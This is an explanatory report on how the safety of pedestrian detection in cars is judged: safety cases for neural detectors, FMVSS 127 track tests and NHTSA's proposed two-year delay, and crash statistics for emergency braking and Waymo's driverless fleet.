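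Burton and colleagues also ran an experiment on a pedestrian recognition network that was required to find partly hidden people, such as someone behind a pushchair. Counting how many of these people the network misses doesn't show which hidden body parts cause the misses, so the researchers looked inside the network for feature maps (sets of filter outputs) that responded to the lower half of the body. In 383 images from Munich, the ten maps they list were active for 80 to 85% of people. When they covered the lower half of each detected person, activity fell to between 5 and 25%.

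The result suggests that a test with many people hidden from the waist up could give a misleadingly good score, because their legs would still be visible. Khoshkdahan and colleagues later found that hidden legs reduce detection more than hidden heads, which supports this. But Burton and colleagues selected these maps because the maps responded to legs, and measured the maps' activity rather than how many people the network missed. The experiment gives developers a good reason to test hidden legs separately, but it doesn't establish that the network depends on legs to find people.

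Burton and colleagues apply the same questions to mathematical proofs of robustness. Such a proof can show that no change up to a certain size to a particular image will alter the network's answer, which ordinary tests cannot show, however many are run. But the proof covers only images close to that image, and its assumptions about the network's internals may have little to do with rain or dirt on a lens. They conclude that each of the methods then available had limited value for a safety case, and that developers would need to combine several.

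### KI-Absicherung and detectors that recognise body parts

The German project KI-Absicherung (roughly "safeguarding AI") aimed to make the safety of in-car AI verifiable, using pedestrian detection as its example. It had 28 partners and funding from the federal economics ministry. According to Fraunhofer, networks for this task still fell short of normal safety expectations, and developers lacked both suitable measures and a logical structure for the safety argument.

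Fraunhofer suggests limiting the claim to cases where the detector performs well enough. A safety case might cover only people who are 50 to 250 centimetres tall, 3 to 50 metres away and less than half hidden. The rest of the car then has to work within these limits. With a delay of half a second and braking at 5 m/s² on a wet road, a car can stop within 50 metres only if it is travelling at 72 km/h or less. A child more than half hidden behind a parked car falls outside the claim, so the car must use another sensor or a lower speed to address that risk.

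This and similar work has not produced a generally accepted safety case. In the Oldenburg dissertation he defended in December 2025, Feifel writes that automated driving still has no conclusive and widely accepted safety argument. For pedestrian detection, he says such an argument can't be made because the methods and measures to support it are missing. Borg and colleagues call their own case for a pedestrian detector complete, which is compatible with Feifel's view because SMIRK's case is complete only for an empty simulated road.

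Feifel's solution is a detector that people can interpret because it is trained to recognise body parts. Most other methods explain a network after training, for example by highlighting the parts of an image that influenced a decision, and Feifel considers their value limited. In his detector, the training loss falls when the network gives similar internal values to all examples of one body part and different values to other parts. When the detector reports a person, engineers can see which parts it found and how closely each matches what it learned.

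One measure of how well a network separates such groups is the silhouette coefficient:

s = (b − a)/max(a, b)

For a given example, a is its average distance from the other examples of the same body part, and b is its average distance from those in the nearest other group. If a is 1 and b is 4, s is 0.75. A value near 1 means the groups are clearly separated, and a value near 0 means they overlap.

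Feifel reports that his detectors performed as well as leading ones and that this kind of training helped them generalise. One detector was trained on labelled synthetic images and unlabelled real ones, and it worked on real streets. If that holds more widely, developers could train detectors on rare kinds of pedestrian without photographing and labelling so many of them.

Interpretability helps engineers find the cause of a mistake. If a detector misses a woman behind a parked car and its output shows that it found her head but not her legs, they know what to add to the training data. But a detector can also give a clear explanation for a wrong answer. A poster of a footballer has a head, arms and legs, so a detector could recognise every part correctly and still raise a false alarm. A safety case could use interpretability to support a claim that developers understand the detector's weaknesses,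 but it would still need measured miss rates.

### Objections to safety cases

Safety cases tend to confirm what their writers set out to show, because a team whose job is to argue that a car is safe will look mainly for supporting evidence and may interpret unclear results generously. SMIRK's team had no car to sell and published everything, yet it tested one requirement against a looser limit and counted a collision at nearly full speed as a success. Accountability is also difficult, because the companies involved were so worried about liability that the project largely removed the record of which partner had contributed what.

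The usual reply is to have independent critics try to prove the case wrong. Burton and colleagues' approach gives them a precise target, a situation that satisfies every assumption but in which the detector fails to perform as the case claims. For SMIRK, that might be a construction worker standing 40 metres away in clear daylight whom the monitor rejects. This works only if the critics have access to the images, the software and the test results. Carmakers rarely publish these, so regulators would have to demand access.

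A second objection is that a safety case rarely gives a number for how confident anyone should be in its conclusion. If a case depends on six independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is 74%. A reader who sees good support for each claim can easily miss this. Defenders can reply that such percentages would mostly be guesses, since nobody can measure the probability that a list of hazards is complete. Authors can still give a statistical range for every test result and state which claims depend on judgement. A regulator can then see where more evidence would help most, even without an overall figure.

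Developers also can't list every situation in advance. SMIRK's team could list everything in its simulated world because the team had put it there, but on a real street someone will eventually cross in a costume that no developer listed. Limiting the operating conditions helps with weather and speed, but carmakers can't control what pedestrians wear or carry. Monitors can catch some unfamiliar inputs, but they can also reject ordinary people, as SMIRK's did.

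Developers can estimate how often their cars will meet a kind of pedestrian they haven't yet recorded. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. Suppose a carmaker records 100,000 pedestrians and sorts them into kinds, and 40 kinds appear only once. About 40 in 100,000 future pedestrians, or one in 2,500, will be of a new kind. This gives the safety case a figure that developers can check as the cars drive further. The figure depends on how finely they divide the kinds and on whether they recorded pedestrians in the places where the cars will drive, and it doesn't show how many of the new kinds the detector would miss.

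Retraining creates a more practical problem. The new detector may miss different people even if its miss rate is unchanged, so the old test results no longer support the safety case. The hazards, the requirements and much of the argument remain valid, and a team can rerun its tests automatically. Borg and colleagues suggest using SMIRK to research safety cases that developers update along with the system.

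However, rerunning the same tests gradually makes them less convincing. Suppose each of 20 versions misses 1% of people, and developers test them all on the same 300 people. Each version has about a 5% chance of finding all 300. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version does so is about 63%. Versions trained on similar images tend to miss the same people, which lowers that chance, but a team that releases the best performer may still be choosing a version that was lucky rather than better. The team needs new people for the final test of each major version, which is expensive because a claim about children alone may require 3,000 children.

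End-to-end networks, which turn camera images directly into driving commands, challenge the whole approach because they may have no pedestrian detector to examine. The first two stages of AMLAS turn a requirement for the car into a narrower one for a component, such as finding 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres. If one network does all the driving, its requirement is nearly the same as the car's, and image tests can't show whether the network meets it.

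Developers can still argue from the behaviour of the whole car, as SMIRK's team did with its driving scenarios. They can also look for parts of the network that respond to pedestrians, using methods like Burton and colleagues', or add a separate system that checks the planned path, as Waymo does. These methods give useful evidence, but they don't fully replace tests of the detector. Image tests can cover thousands of different people in an afternoon. To get the same variety from driving tests, developers must simulate or stage an encounter with each person.

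## Testing the whole car on a track

Track tests measure whether a complete car, including its camera, software and brakes, stops before it reaches a pedestrian. Testers drive the car towards a dummy at a set speed without touching the brakes and record whether the car hits it.

### A single test run

In one test, a dummy crosses from the right in front of a car travelling at 60 km/h. The dummy is a soft adult figure with moving legs that looks like a person to a camera and reflects radar like one. A motorised platform pulls it across a dry track at a walking pace of 5 km/h. A computer times the dummy's start so that the middle of the car's front will hit it if the car doesn't brake. In a night test, the only light comes from the car's headlamps. Under the strictest pass criterion, the car must not touch the dummy.

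A car needs more distance to stop at higher speeds, so the software has to decide to brake while the dummy is further from the car's path. Braking at 8 m/s², a car needs about 17 metres to stop from 60 km/h. If it also needs half a second to confirm the person and build up the brakes, it has to respond 1.5 seconds before it would hit the dummy. At that moment, the dummy is still 1.2 metres outside the path of a car 1.8 metres wide. At 10 km/h, the car doesn't have to respond until the dummy reaches the edge of its path. To pass the test at 60 km/h, the car therefore has to brake hard for someone who could still stop in time, as many people do on a real street.

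### The American standard

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127 is the American braking rule whose deadline NHTSA wants to delay. It covers cars, vans and pickups with a loaded weight of up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg), according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, by the test-equipment maker 4activeSystems, sorts the standard's pedestrian tests into three groups, in which the pedestrian crosses the road, stands in the car's path or walks along it. The table gives the speeds and lighting for each test.

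| What the dummy does | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult walks across from the right, to the middle of the car's front | 10–60 km/h | day, low beams, high beams |
| Adult walks across from the right, a quarter of the way across the front | 10–60 km/h | day |
| Adult runs across from the left | 10–60 km/h | day |
| Child comes out from behind parked vehicles on the right | 10–50 km/h | day |
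| Adult stands in the car's path | 10–55 km/h | day, low beams, high beams |
| Adult walks ahead of the car in the same direction | 10–65 km/h | day, low beams, high beams |

That makes 12 combinations of movement and light. NHTSA can choose any speed within each range, and the car must avoid the dummy every time.

The standard also sets requirements beyond these tests. Pedestrian braking must work at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h (45 mph), although the fastest pedestrian test is at 65 km/h (NHTSA, 2024). The car must warn the driver if a fault or blocked sensor stops the system from meeting the standard. Carmakers may not fit a switch whose only purpose is to turn off automatic braking, except for law enforcement. In two further tests, the car must not brake hard when it drives over a steel plate or passes between two parked vehicles.

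The *FMVSS 127 whitepaper* (2026) from VBOX Automotive, another supplier of test equipment, describes detecting pedestrians at night under low beams as the rule's hardest engineering requirement. Low beams point slightly downwards to avoid dazzling other drivers, so they light a distant person's legs much better than the head and chest.

### Other tests and ratings

UN Regulation 152, which applies in the European Union, Japan and many other countries, is more lenient. Its pedestrian test uses a child dummy crossing at 5 km/h in daylight. The car must avoid the dummy at lower speeds, but at speeds nearer 60 km/h it may hit the dummy if it has slowed down enough first. Testers can repeat a failed run, and the car can pass even if up to 10% of runs fail.

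Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, gives a car partial credit for slowing down even if it doesn't avoid the collision. It tests both by day and at night. It also tests a car turning across a pedestrian's path, which the US standard FMVSS 127 does not.

The IIHS also rates cars by how much they slow down. In tests with the car travelling at 12 and 25 mph, an adult crosses in front of it or a child comes out from behind parked cars. In tests at 25 and 37 mph, an adult walks along the lane. The institute repeats the adult tests in the dark, first with low beams and then with high beams.

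All of these are much stricter than the voluntary commitment that twenty carmakers made in 2016. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) explains that a system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car that slowed from 25 to 15 mph before hitting the vehicle in front could therefore qualify. The last participating manufacturer met its final target in 2026.

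NHTSA's consumer ratings were due to include pedestrian braking from the 2026 model year, but the agency postponed this to the 2027 model year (NHTSA, 2025). In September 2026 it published what it called its first pedestrian safety test results. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* describes tests that fire model heads and legs at the bonnet, windscreen area and bumper to measure how badly the car would injure someone it hit. 102 models from 10 manufacturers passed. These tests don't cover braking, so a car could pass without being able to detect a pedestrian. NHTSA reports its evaluation of pedestrian braking separately.

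### How real cars have performed

No vehicle in NHTSA's 2020 research met every requirement of the later standard. In 2023 the agency ran pedestrian tests on five vehicles. According to Teledyne FLIR's *FMVSS No. 127 Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Test Report*, the smallest and lightest vehicle passed every scenario, and the other four each failed at least two. Teledyne FLIR sells thermal cameras, so it benefits if carmakers believe their current sensors will perform poorly.

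NHTSA draws the more hopeful conclusion that good performance doesn't seem to require expensive equipment. One of the five vehicles it tested met the performance requirements without having been designed for them, and cost less than the average new car. But a light car is easier to stop than a large pickup, and one success is weak evidence that every model can comply.

The agency also points to rapid progress in an IIHS test in which the car approaches a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h. The share of models that avoided a collision in every run rose from 10% in the 2023 model year to 56% in 2024. That is impressive, but a stationary car is much larger than a pedestrian and doesn't step out from the side, so the result is weak evidence of how well a car detects a person in the dark.

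The most detailed recent pedestrian results are for work vehicles. IIHS (2026) rated seven cargo vans and four heavy pickups in October, using the same tests it uses for passenger cars.

| Pedestrian rating | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| Good | Chevrolet BrightDrop 400, Rivian RCV-Delivery 500 |
| Acceptable | Mercedes-Benz Sprinter 2500, Ford F-350, Ram 3500 |
| Marginal | Ford Transit T250, Ram ProMaster 2500, Chevrolet Silverado 3500HD, GMC Sierra 3500 |
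| Poor | Chevrolet Express 2500, GMC Savana 2500 |

The two vans rated poor have no automatic braking. Those rated marginal didn't slow enough in most of the night tests with the adult dummy, and some vehicles did substantially worse with low beams than with high beams. The four pickups exceed the weight limit of FMVSS 127, so the standard wouldn't require them to improve.

Several vehicles, including the F-350 and the Ram 3500, had more trouble with the child by day than with the adult at night. In some runs the system detected the child at a distance and then lost it as the vehicle got closer. The IIHS suspects that the tall fronts of these vehicles are the cause, because the sensors sit near the rear-view mirror and face out over the bonnet.

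A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the camera is 1.9 metres above the road, and the front edge of the bonnet is 1.3 metres high and 1.9 metres ahead of the camera. At 12 mph the car needs 1.8 metres to stop. If a child 1.2 metres tall is that far from the bumper, the bonnet hides about the lowest 73 centimetres, or 60% of the child's height. The detector has to recognise the child from the head and chest alone, or the tracker has to retain an earlier detection.

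A good rating for one kind of obstacle doesn't guarantee a good rating for another. The Rivian van was rated good for avoiding pedestrians but marginal for avoiding other vehicles, and the F-350 was rated acceptable for pedestrians but poor for vehicles. In the vehicle tests, several systems gave no warning and didn't slow in most runs with a motorcycle target.

A pedestrian's clothing can affect the result as much as the choice of car. In the IIHS test of reflective clothing, the Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 did worse than the Subaru, each hitting the dummy in more than four-fifths of its runs. Reflective strips may cause trouble because they appear to the camera as bright bars with a dark gap where the body should be, unlike the people in most training images. Three models are too few to show how common the problem is. But since FMVSS 127 doesn't test reflective clothing, a car could meet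 the standard and still fail to brake for a roadworker at night.

### The dispute over "no contact"

The main opponent of the American standard is the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group whose members include General Motors, Toyota and Volkswagen. Shepardson reported for Reuters that the group called the requirement to avoid a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) "practically impossible with available technology". That complaint wasn't about pedestrians. NHTSA's 2023 proposal required the car to avoid the vehicle ahead by itself only at up to 80 km/h, and at up to 100 km/h when the driver was already braking.

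The Alliance's 2024 petition against the rule also raised objections that apply to the pedestrian tests. The Alliance asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, less than the roughly 24 km/h that carmakers had sought earlier. It also asked that a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five out of seven runs, because the moment a system brakes varies from run to run. In NHTSA's research on three vehicles, that moment varied by at least 0.15 seconds.

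At 60 km/h, a car travels 2.5 metres in 0.15 seconds. A car that would only just have stopped in time hits the dummy at about 23 km/h if it brakes 0.15 seconds later. Allowing cars to touch the dummy at up to 10 km/h would have let them brake only 0.03 seconds later, so it would have helped carmakers little.

Repeated runs would have made a much bigger difference. The table shows a car's chance of passing all 12 combinations if it is equally likely to avoid the dummy in each and the runs are independent.

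| Chance of avoiding the dummy in one run | Passes with one run of each test | Passes with five successes in seven runs of each |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7% | 15% |
| 90% | 28% | 73% |
| 99% | 89% | over 99.9% |

A car that hit the dummy in one run out of ten would probably pass under the carmakers' proposal. Under NHTSA's rule, even a car that hit it in one run out of 100 would have an 11% chance of failing at least one run. Carmakers therefore have to design cars that avoid the dummy in far more than 99% of runs. One way is to make the car brake earlier, but that risks more needless braking.

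The petition noted that the American standard for ordinary brakes allows several attempts at some tests. NHTSA replied that the two kinds of test are different. One difference, which the carmakers had themselves pointed out, is that a human driver presses the pedal in the brake tests. The carmaker doesn't control how the driver presses it, whereas the timing of automatic braking depends on the carmaker's design. NHTSA also said that manufacturers are responsible for variation between cars of the same model, as they are under every other safety standard.

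The agency conceded that the rule is "technology-forcing", meaning it requires more than most current cars can do. American law allows this as long as the standard is practicable, and NHTSA argued that a standard can be practicable even if no existing car meets every part of it. The Alliance answered that one vehicle passing some of the time proves very little. In the tests with a vehicle ahead, the best car had avoided contact at every speed and in every scenario, but not in every run of the hardest scenario.

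The two sides also disagree about cost. The Alliance's president, John Bozzella, told Congress that the rule would require "more costly systems that won't improve driver or pedestrian safety", according to Just Auto's *New US emergency braking rule practically impossible*. In the 2024 rule, NHTSA estimated the cost at $354 million a year. It expected every car to need better software and 5% to also need a radar, which would cost about five times as much per car as the software. The total came to at most $680,000 for each life saved or equivalent reduction in injuries, while the transport department values a life at $11.6 million. Costs would have to be about 17 times higher to equal the benefits, so the stronger objection is that the technology may not work reliably enough.

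NHTSA rejected nearly all of the petition in November 2024, though it corrected an error in the hidden-pedestrian test and clarified the rules for warnings. Bozzella called the decision "wrong on the merits" and "wrong on the science" in Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Statement on NHTSA’s Rejection of Automatic Emergency Braking Petition* (2024). On 17 January, Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) petitioned a federal appeals court in Washington to review the rule.

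Three days later, a new administration took office. Bozzella wrote to Donald Trump urging him to reconsider the rule, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2025), and NHTSA delayed the November corrections until 20 March. Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (April 2026) that the lawsuit and the freeze had left carmakers unsure when the rule would take effect and in what form.

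### The proposed delay

NHTSA's proposal of 24 November 2026 would move the main deadline for automatic emergency braking by two years, to September 2031, and give small manufacturers until September 2032. *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency's announcement, bases the delay on preliminary tests of 2025 models, which had trouble "consistently avoiding contact" at high speed and in low light. The announcement gives no failure rates and doesn't separate the pedestrian tests from those with a vehicle ahead.

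NHTSA had sounded far more confident when it issued the rule in 2024. Its deputy administrator, Sophie Shulman, said the technology was "mature enough" to require in all new cars, and the agency expected many vehicles to comply before the deadline.

The test results for 2025 models are weak evidence for delaying the deadline. Many of these cars went on sale within months of the final rule, so their designers had no time to respond to it, and the deadline was still more than four years away. The results show that carmakers weren't meeting the standard voluntarily, which is the usual reason for making a standard compulsory. They would be stronger evidence for a delay if they also showed that the newest systems had stopped improving.

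In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, Chase (2026) gives the safety groups' response to the extension. Cathy Chase, who leads Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, argues that carmakers already had more than five years to comply, and that about 90% of new cars have some form of automatic braking. That 90% can include systems that cannot detect pedestrians, which weakens her second point. She also finds it odd that the same government is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking. The two policies are compatible because driverless taxis can carry more expensive sensors than family cars, but they imply very different levels of confidence in the technology.

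If NHTSA's estimate of 362 lives saved a year applies once every car on the road complies, each year's new cars would save about that many lives over their lifetimes. A two-year delay in compliance could therefore lead to up to about 720 more deaths, including people in cars. The number would be lower if many models met the standard early or if the delay led to better systems.

NHTSA's 2023 proposal gave carmakers three years to meet most of the requirements and a fourth year for the hardest pedestrian tests in the dark. The agency dropped this split when it extended the deadline to five years for all the requirements. It could have compromised by restoring the split, which would have kept the easier tests on schedule for 2029.

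The new proposal also clarifies how far test speeds can vary and adds a procedure for checking that the car warns the driver of a malfunction. Carmakers asked for such a procedure in 2024, but NHTSA refused. The agency is asking for data on needless braking and whether the core requirements are practicable, so it may change more than the date. The public can comment for 60 days after the proposal is officially published.

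### How much a pass is worth

A pass is good evidence that all the parts of a car's system can work together to brake for a clearly visible adult on a dry road, which image tests can't show. It is much weaker evidence of reliability. By the same statistical reasoning that applied to the detector tests, a car that avoids the dummy in all 12 combinations, with one run of each, could still hit it in up to 22% of such runs. Repeating the runs would narrow that range, but only for the dummies and movements tested.

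The Tempe crash shows how much the scenarios leave out. Uber's car was travelling at about 45 mph, just within the range where FMVSS 127 requires pedestrian braking to work but faster than any of its pedestrian tests. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle, but none of the tests uses a dummy pushing one. The standard also has no tests with cyclists, groups of people, wheelchairs, rain or wet roads. Streetsblog USA's *Feds Propose Automatic Braking Rule But It's Not Strong Enough, Advocates Warn* (2023) reports that the League of American Bicyclists complained about the lack of cyclist tests when NHTSA proposed the rule.

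The largest gap is on fast roads. In 2019, 47% of the pedestrians killed by the front of a car or light truck were on roads with speed limits of 45 mph or more. Many drivers on these roads go faster than 45 mph, and above that speed the standard doesn't require the car to brake for pedestrians. NHTSA accepts that real roads vary in ways its tests can't cover efficiently, and says it allowed for this when it estimated how many lives the rule would save.

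Carmakers also know the tests in advance and can buy the same dummies. Even without cheating, engineers who keep adjusting a detector until it reliably finds one adult and one child figure may improve it more on those figures than on people, just as detectors tuned to one benchmark did worse on unfamiliar streets. NHTSA can choose the test speed, which makes it harder to tune a car for a few exact runs, but the dummies stay the same. A few unannounced tests with different clothing, heights and movements would reveal more than many repeats of the published ones.

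A result also applies only to the software the car was running during the test. Hyundai's recall in May 2026 made its cars brake later to reduce needless stops, so a test from before the update may overstate how well the same car avoids a pedestrian now. An update can also improve a car that did badly. Testers would have to repeat at least the hardest runs after any update to the detector, the tracker or brake timing.

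## Judging safety from the record on public roads

Track tests show whether a car avoids a dummy in a few staged situations. The car's record on public roads shows how often it hits people in ordinary traffic, but that record is reliable only after a very large amount of driving.

### How many miles are enough

The rule for detector tests with no errors also works for driving. If a fleet drives n miles without killing a pedestrian, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of pedestrian deaths per mile is below 3/n. This is because a fleet that kills r pedestrians per mile has an e^(−rn) chance of driving n miles without killing one, and that chance falls to 5% when rn reaches about 3.

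American drivers kill about one pedestrian every 510 million miles. To show that it does no worse, a driverless fleet would need to drive three times that distance, or about 1.5 billion miles, without a pedestrian death. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take 70 years to drive that far.

Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, because it would have only a 22% chance of driving 1.5 billion miles without a pedestrian death. After one death, the distance needed rises to 2.4 billion miles. The fleet would have to drive about 10 billion miles to have an 80% chance of being shown to be safer than human drivers.

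In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, concluded that test driving alone can't establish a car's safety before it goes on sale, because that would take hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles.

One reply is to count events more common than deaths. The table applies the same rule to four kinds of event, and its last two rows use human crash rates from Waymo and the IIHS.

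| Event | How often it happens with human drivers | Miles without one needed to show a fleet is no worse |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian death, whole US | once per 510 million miles | 1.5 billion |
| Traffic death of any kind, whole US | once per 91 million miles | 270 million |
| Crash that injures a pedestrian, Waymo's cities | once per 2.9 million miles | 9 million |
| Police-reported crash of any kind, Waymo's cities | once per 250,000 miles | 740,000 |

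*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) applied this reasoning to 6.1 million miles of supervised driving. That was enough to detect moderate or large differences in the rate of minor collisions, but not in the rate of severe ones. The data also included simulated collisions, which show what the car would probably have hit if its supervisor had not taken over.

Counting minor events is a useful way to judge safety only if their rate rises and falls with the rate of deaths. A fleet that rarely scrapes a bumper at 15 mph could still be bad at detecting pedestrians on an unlit road at 45 mph, where a mistake is far more likely to kill.

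Simulation can produce dangerous encounters on demand. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites work by Feng and colleagues that uses reinforcement learning, or machine learning by trial and error, to validate automated cars. But these tests, like SMIRK's, cover only the pedestrians that someone has modelled.

### Emergency braking in everyday use

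Researchers have far more driving to study for emergency braking, because millions of ordinary cars have it. They compare crashes of cars with and without the system. The IIHS estimate of 25 to 27% fewer pedestrian crashes comes from a 2022 study by Jessica Cicchino of models on which the system was optional. This reduces the risk of comparing very different vehicles. However, buyers who paid for the option may have been more careful drivers than those who didn't, or have driven in different places.

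Cicchino compared crashes per insured vehicle and also used quasi-induced exposure, which doesn't require mileage data. This method compares pedestrian crashes with a kind of crash that the system shouldn't affect, such as being hit from behind. Suppose cars without the system hit 100 pedestrians for every 1,000 times they are hit from behind, and cars with it hit 73. The system then appears to prevent 27% of pedestrian crashes.

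False alarms can distort this result. If needless braking made the equipped cars 5% more likely to be hit from behind, a true reduction of 23% would appear as 27%. Counting crashes per insured vehicle avoids this problem and gave a similar answer, which is some reassurance.

The estimated reduction in crashes that injured a pedestrian was slightly larger, at 29 to 30%, according to a 2022 letter to NHTSA from IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI). But Cicchino found no evidence that the systems worked in the dark on roads without street lights, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning.

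About three-quarters of American pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, so this matters more for deaths than for crashes. In the extreme case, a system that prevented 30% of deaths in daylight and none at other times would prevent only 6% of all pedestrian deaths. In the same letter, IIHS and HLDI urged NHTSA to require good performance in the dark instead of just giving credit for it in consumer ratings.

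A newer American estimate is much lower. In January 2025 the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, through which carmakers share data with NHTSA, reported that pedestrian braking reduced frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by 9%. This group includes cyclists, whom many of the systems were not designed to detect, so the figure doesn't contradict Cicchino's better-known one, but it does suggest a smaller benefit across all the people a car might hit.

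All these studies measure the driver and the braking system together. A detector that misses many people can still look useful if drivers avoid hitting most of them, and a good detector can look poor if drivers have stopped paying attention.

### Waymo's figures

A driverless car has no human driver to help it, so its crash record is closer to a test of the system itself. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the main peer-reviewed version and covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025.

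The largest reduction was in injury-causing collisions with other vehicles at intersections, which were 96% less frequent than for human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). The reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians was also statistically significant. Waymo puts the overall reduction in injury crashes over this distance at 79%, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

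By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo counts seven crashes that injured a pedestrian over that distance and calculates that average human drivers would have had 93, a reduction of 93%. If the estimate of 93 crashes is treated as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 84 to 97%, because Waymo's cars had so few crashes.

The record on public roads is still too short to judge safety by pedestrian deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would kill about 0.5 pedestrians in 271.3 million miles, and would have a 59% chance of killing none.

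### The independent study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which the IIHS published as a preprint in July 2026, is the best outside check. It uses crash reports from 2021 to 2024 that companies had to file under a federal order. Until NHTSA amended the order in June 2025, the order covered almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. Human drivers rarely report such minor contact, so a direct count would make automated cars look much worse than human drivers.

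The researchers started with 1,692 reports and had 977 incidents after removing duplicates. They excluded about a quarter of these because the car was off public roads, a person was driving, or they didn't consider the event a crash. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a famous name. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each answer, and they discussed the cases where they didn't.

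They answered "yes" for 80 incidents and "maybe" for 79, and counted both. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver, a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 75%.

This figure depends heavily on how the researchers sorted the incidents. The cars would appear to crash 83% more often than people if all 372 driverless Waymo incidents were counted, and 88% less often if only those marked "yes" were.

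Teoh and colleagues consider their method conservative because companies noted police involvement in only 68% of the incidents marked "yes". But the companies also noted it in 16% of those marked "no", a much larger group. Across all three groups, they noted police involvement in about 180 incidents, more than the 159 the researchers counted. Raising Waymo's crash count in proportion would lower the reduction from 68% to about 64%.

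The companies' descriptions also leave things out. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to read the same kind of reports. Of the incidents involving a named police agency, 46% were classed as unreportable because the description never mentioned the police. On a sample chosen to match the IIHS study's, Jang's method classed 26.8% of incidents as possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% in the IIHS study. If the extra incidents were spread evenly across companies, Waymo's reduction would be about 61%. The exact percentage is uncertain, but none of these corrections comes close to removing the difference.

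Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. The San Francisco figure is based on only 25 crashes, so the true reduction could be from about 4% to 58%. In Austin the rate was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there, in 555,000 miles. Waymo's newer data cover 21 million miles in Austin and show 84% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark.

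### What the data say about pedestrians and darkness

The independent study has very little data on pedestrians. Companies reported 39 incidents in which a car and a pedestrian made contact, and the researchers thought only six might have been reported to the police. One involved a driverless Waymo. The table shows this result beside Waymo's larger dataset and includes cyclists for comparison.

| Data | Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
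|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, pedestrian injured, 271 million miles | 7 | 93 | −93% | −97% to −84% |
| Waymo, cyclist injured, 271 million miles | 9 | 65 | −86% | −94% to −74% |
| IIHS, pedestrian hit, 50 million miles | 1 | 4.2 | −76% | −97% to +69% |
| IIHS, cyclist hit, 50 million miles | 3 | 2.5 | +19% | −62% to +269% |

The IIHS results for both groups are compatible with either a large benefit or some harm. One more pedestrian crash would have cut the apparent reduction from 76% to about 53%. The independent study therefore supports Waymo's claim about crashes in general but adds almost no evidence for its claim about pedestrians.

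About 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Electrek's *Waymo is 2/3 safer than a human driver, says IIHS* calls this interesting because lidar and radar don't need visible light. But the percentages don't show whether Waymo crashes more often per mile in the dark, because nobody has published how many miles it drives at night. Its share may be higher because people take more taxis after dark.

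The counts still allow a rough check. Waymo had 26 crashes in the dark, or 0.52 per million miles driven at any time of day. The rate for human drivers, calculated the same way, was 1.09. Waymo's crash rate in the dark could be as high as theirs only if the share of its miles driven at night were less than half of theirs, which seems unlikely for a taxi service. The counts include crashes of every kind, so they don't show how well the cars avoid pedestrians at night.

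### Whether the human benchmark is fair

Waymo's and the IIHS's benchmarks both leave out freeways. Waymo's gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, while the IIHS's covers whole urban areas. For San Francisco, this includes Oakland and other places where Waymo wasn't driving at the time.

This choice can make a large difference. The table compares injury crashes per million miles for human drivers in the two sources. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so the third column shows the IIHS figures with the same correction.

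| City | IIHS, police-reported | IIHS, with unreported crashes added | Waymo's human benchmark | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

The two sources give similar figures for Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's benchmark is more than three times the IIHS figure. Waymo's may well be the fairer one, because dense city streets have more crashes per mile than suburbs. But Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco would shrink to 64% if measured against the corrected IIHS figure. The two sources also cover different periods, since the IIHS data stop in 2024.

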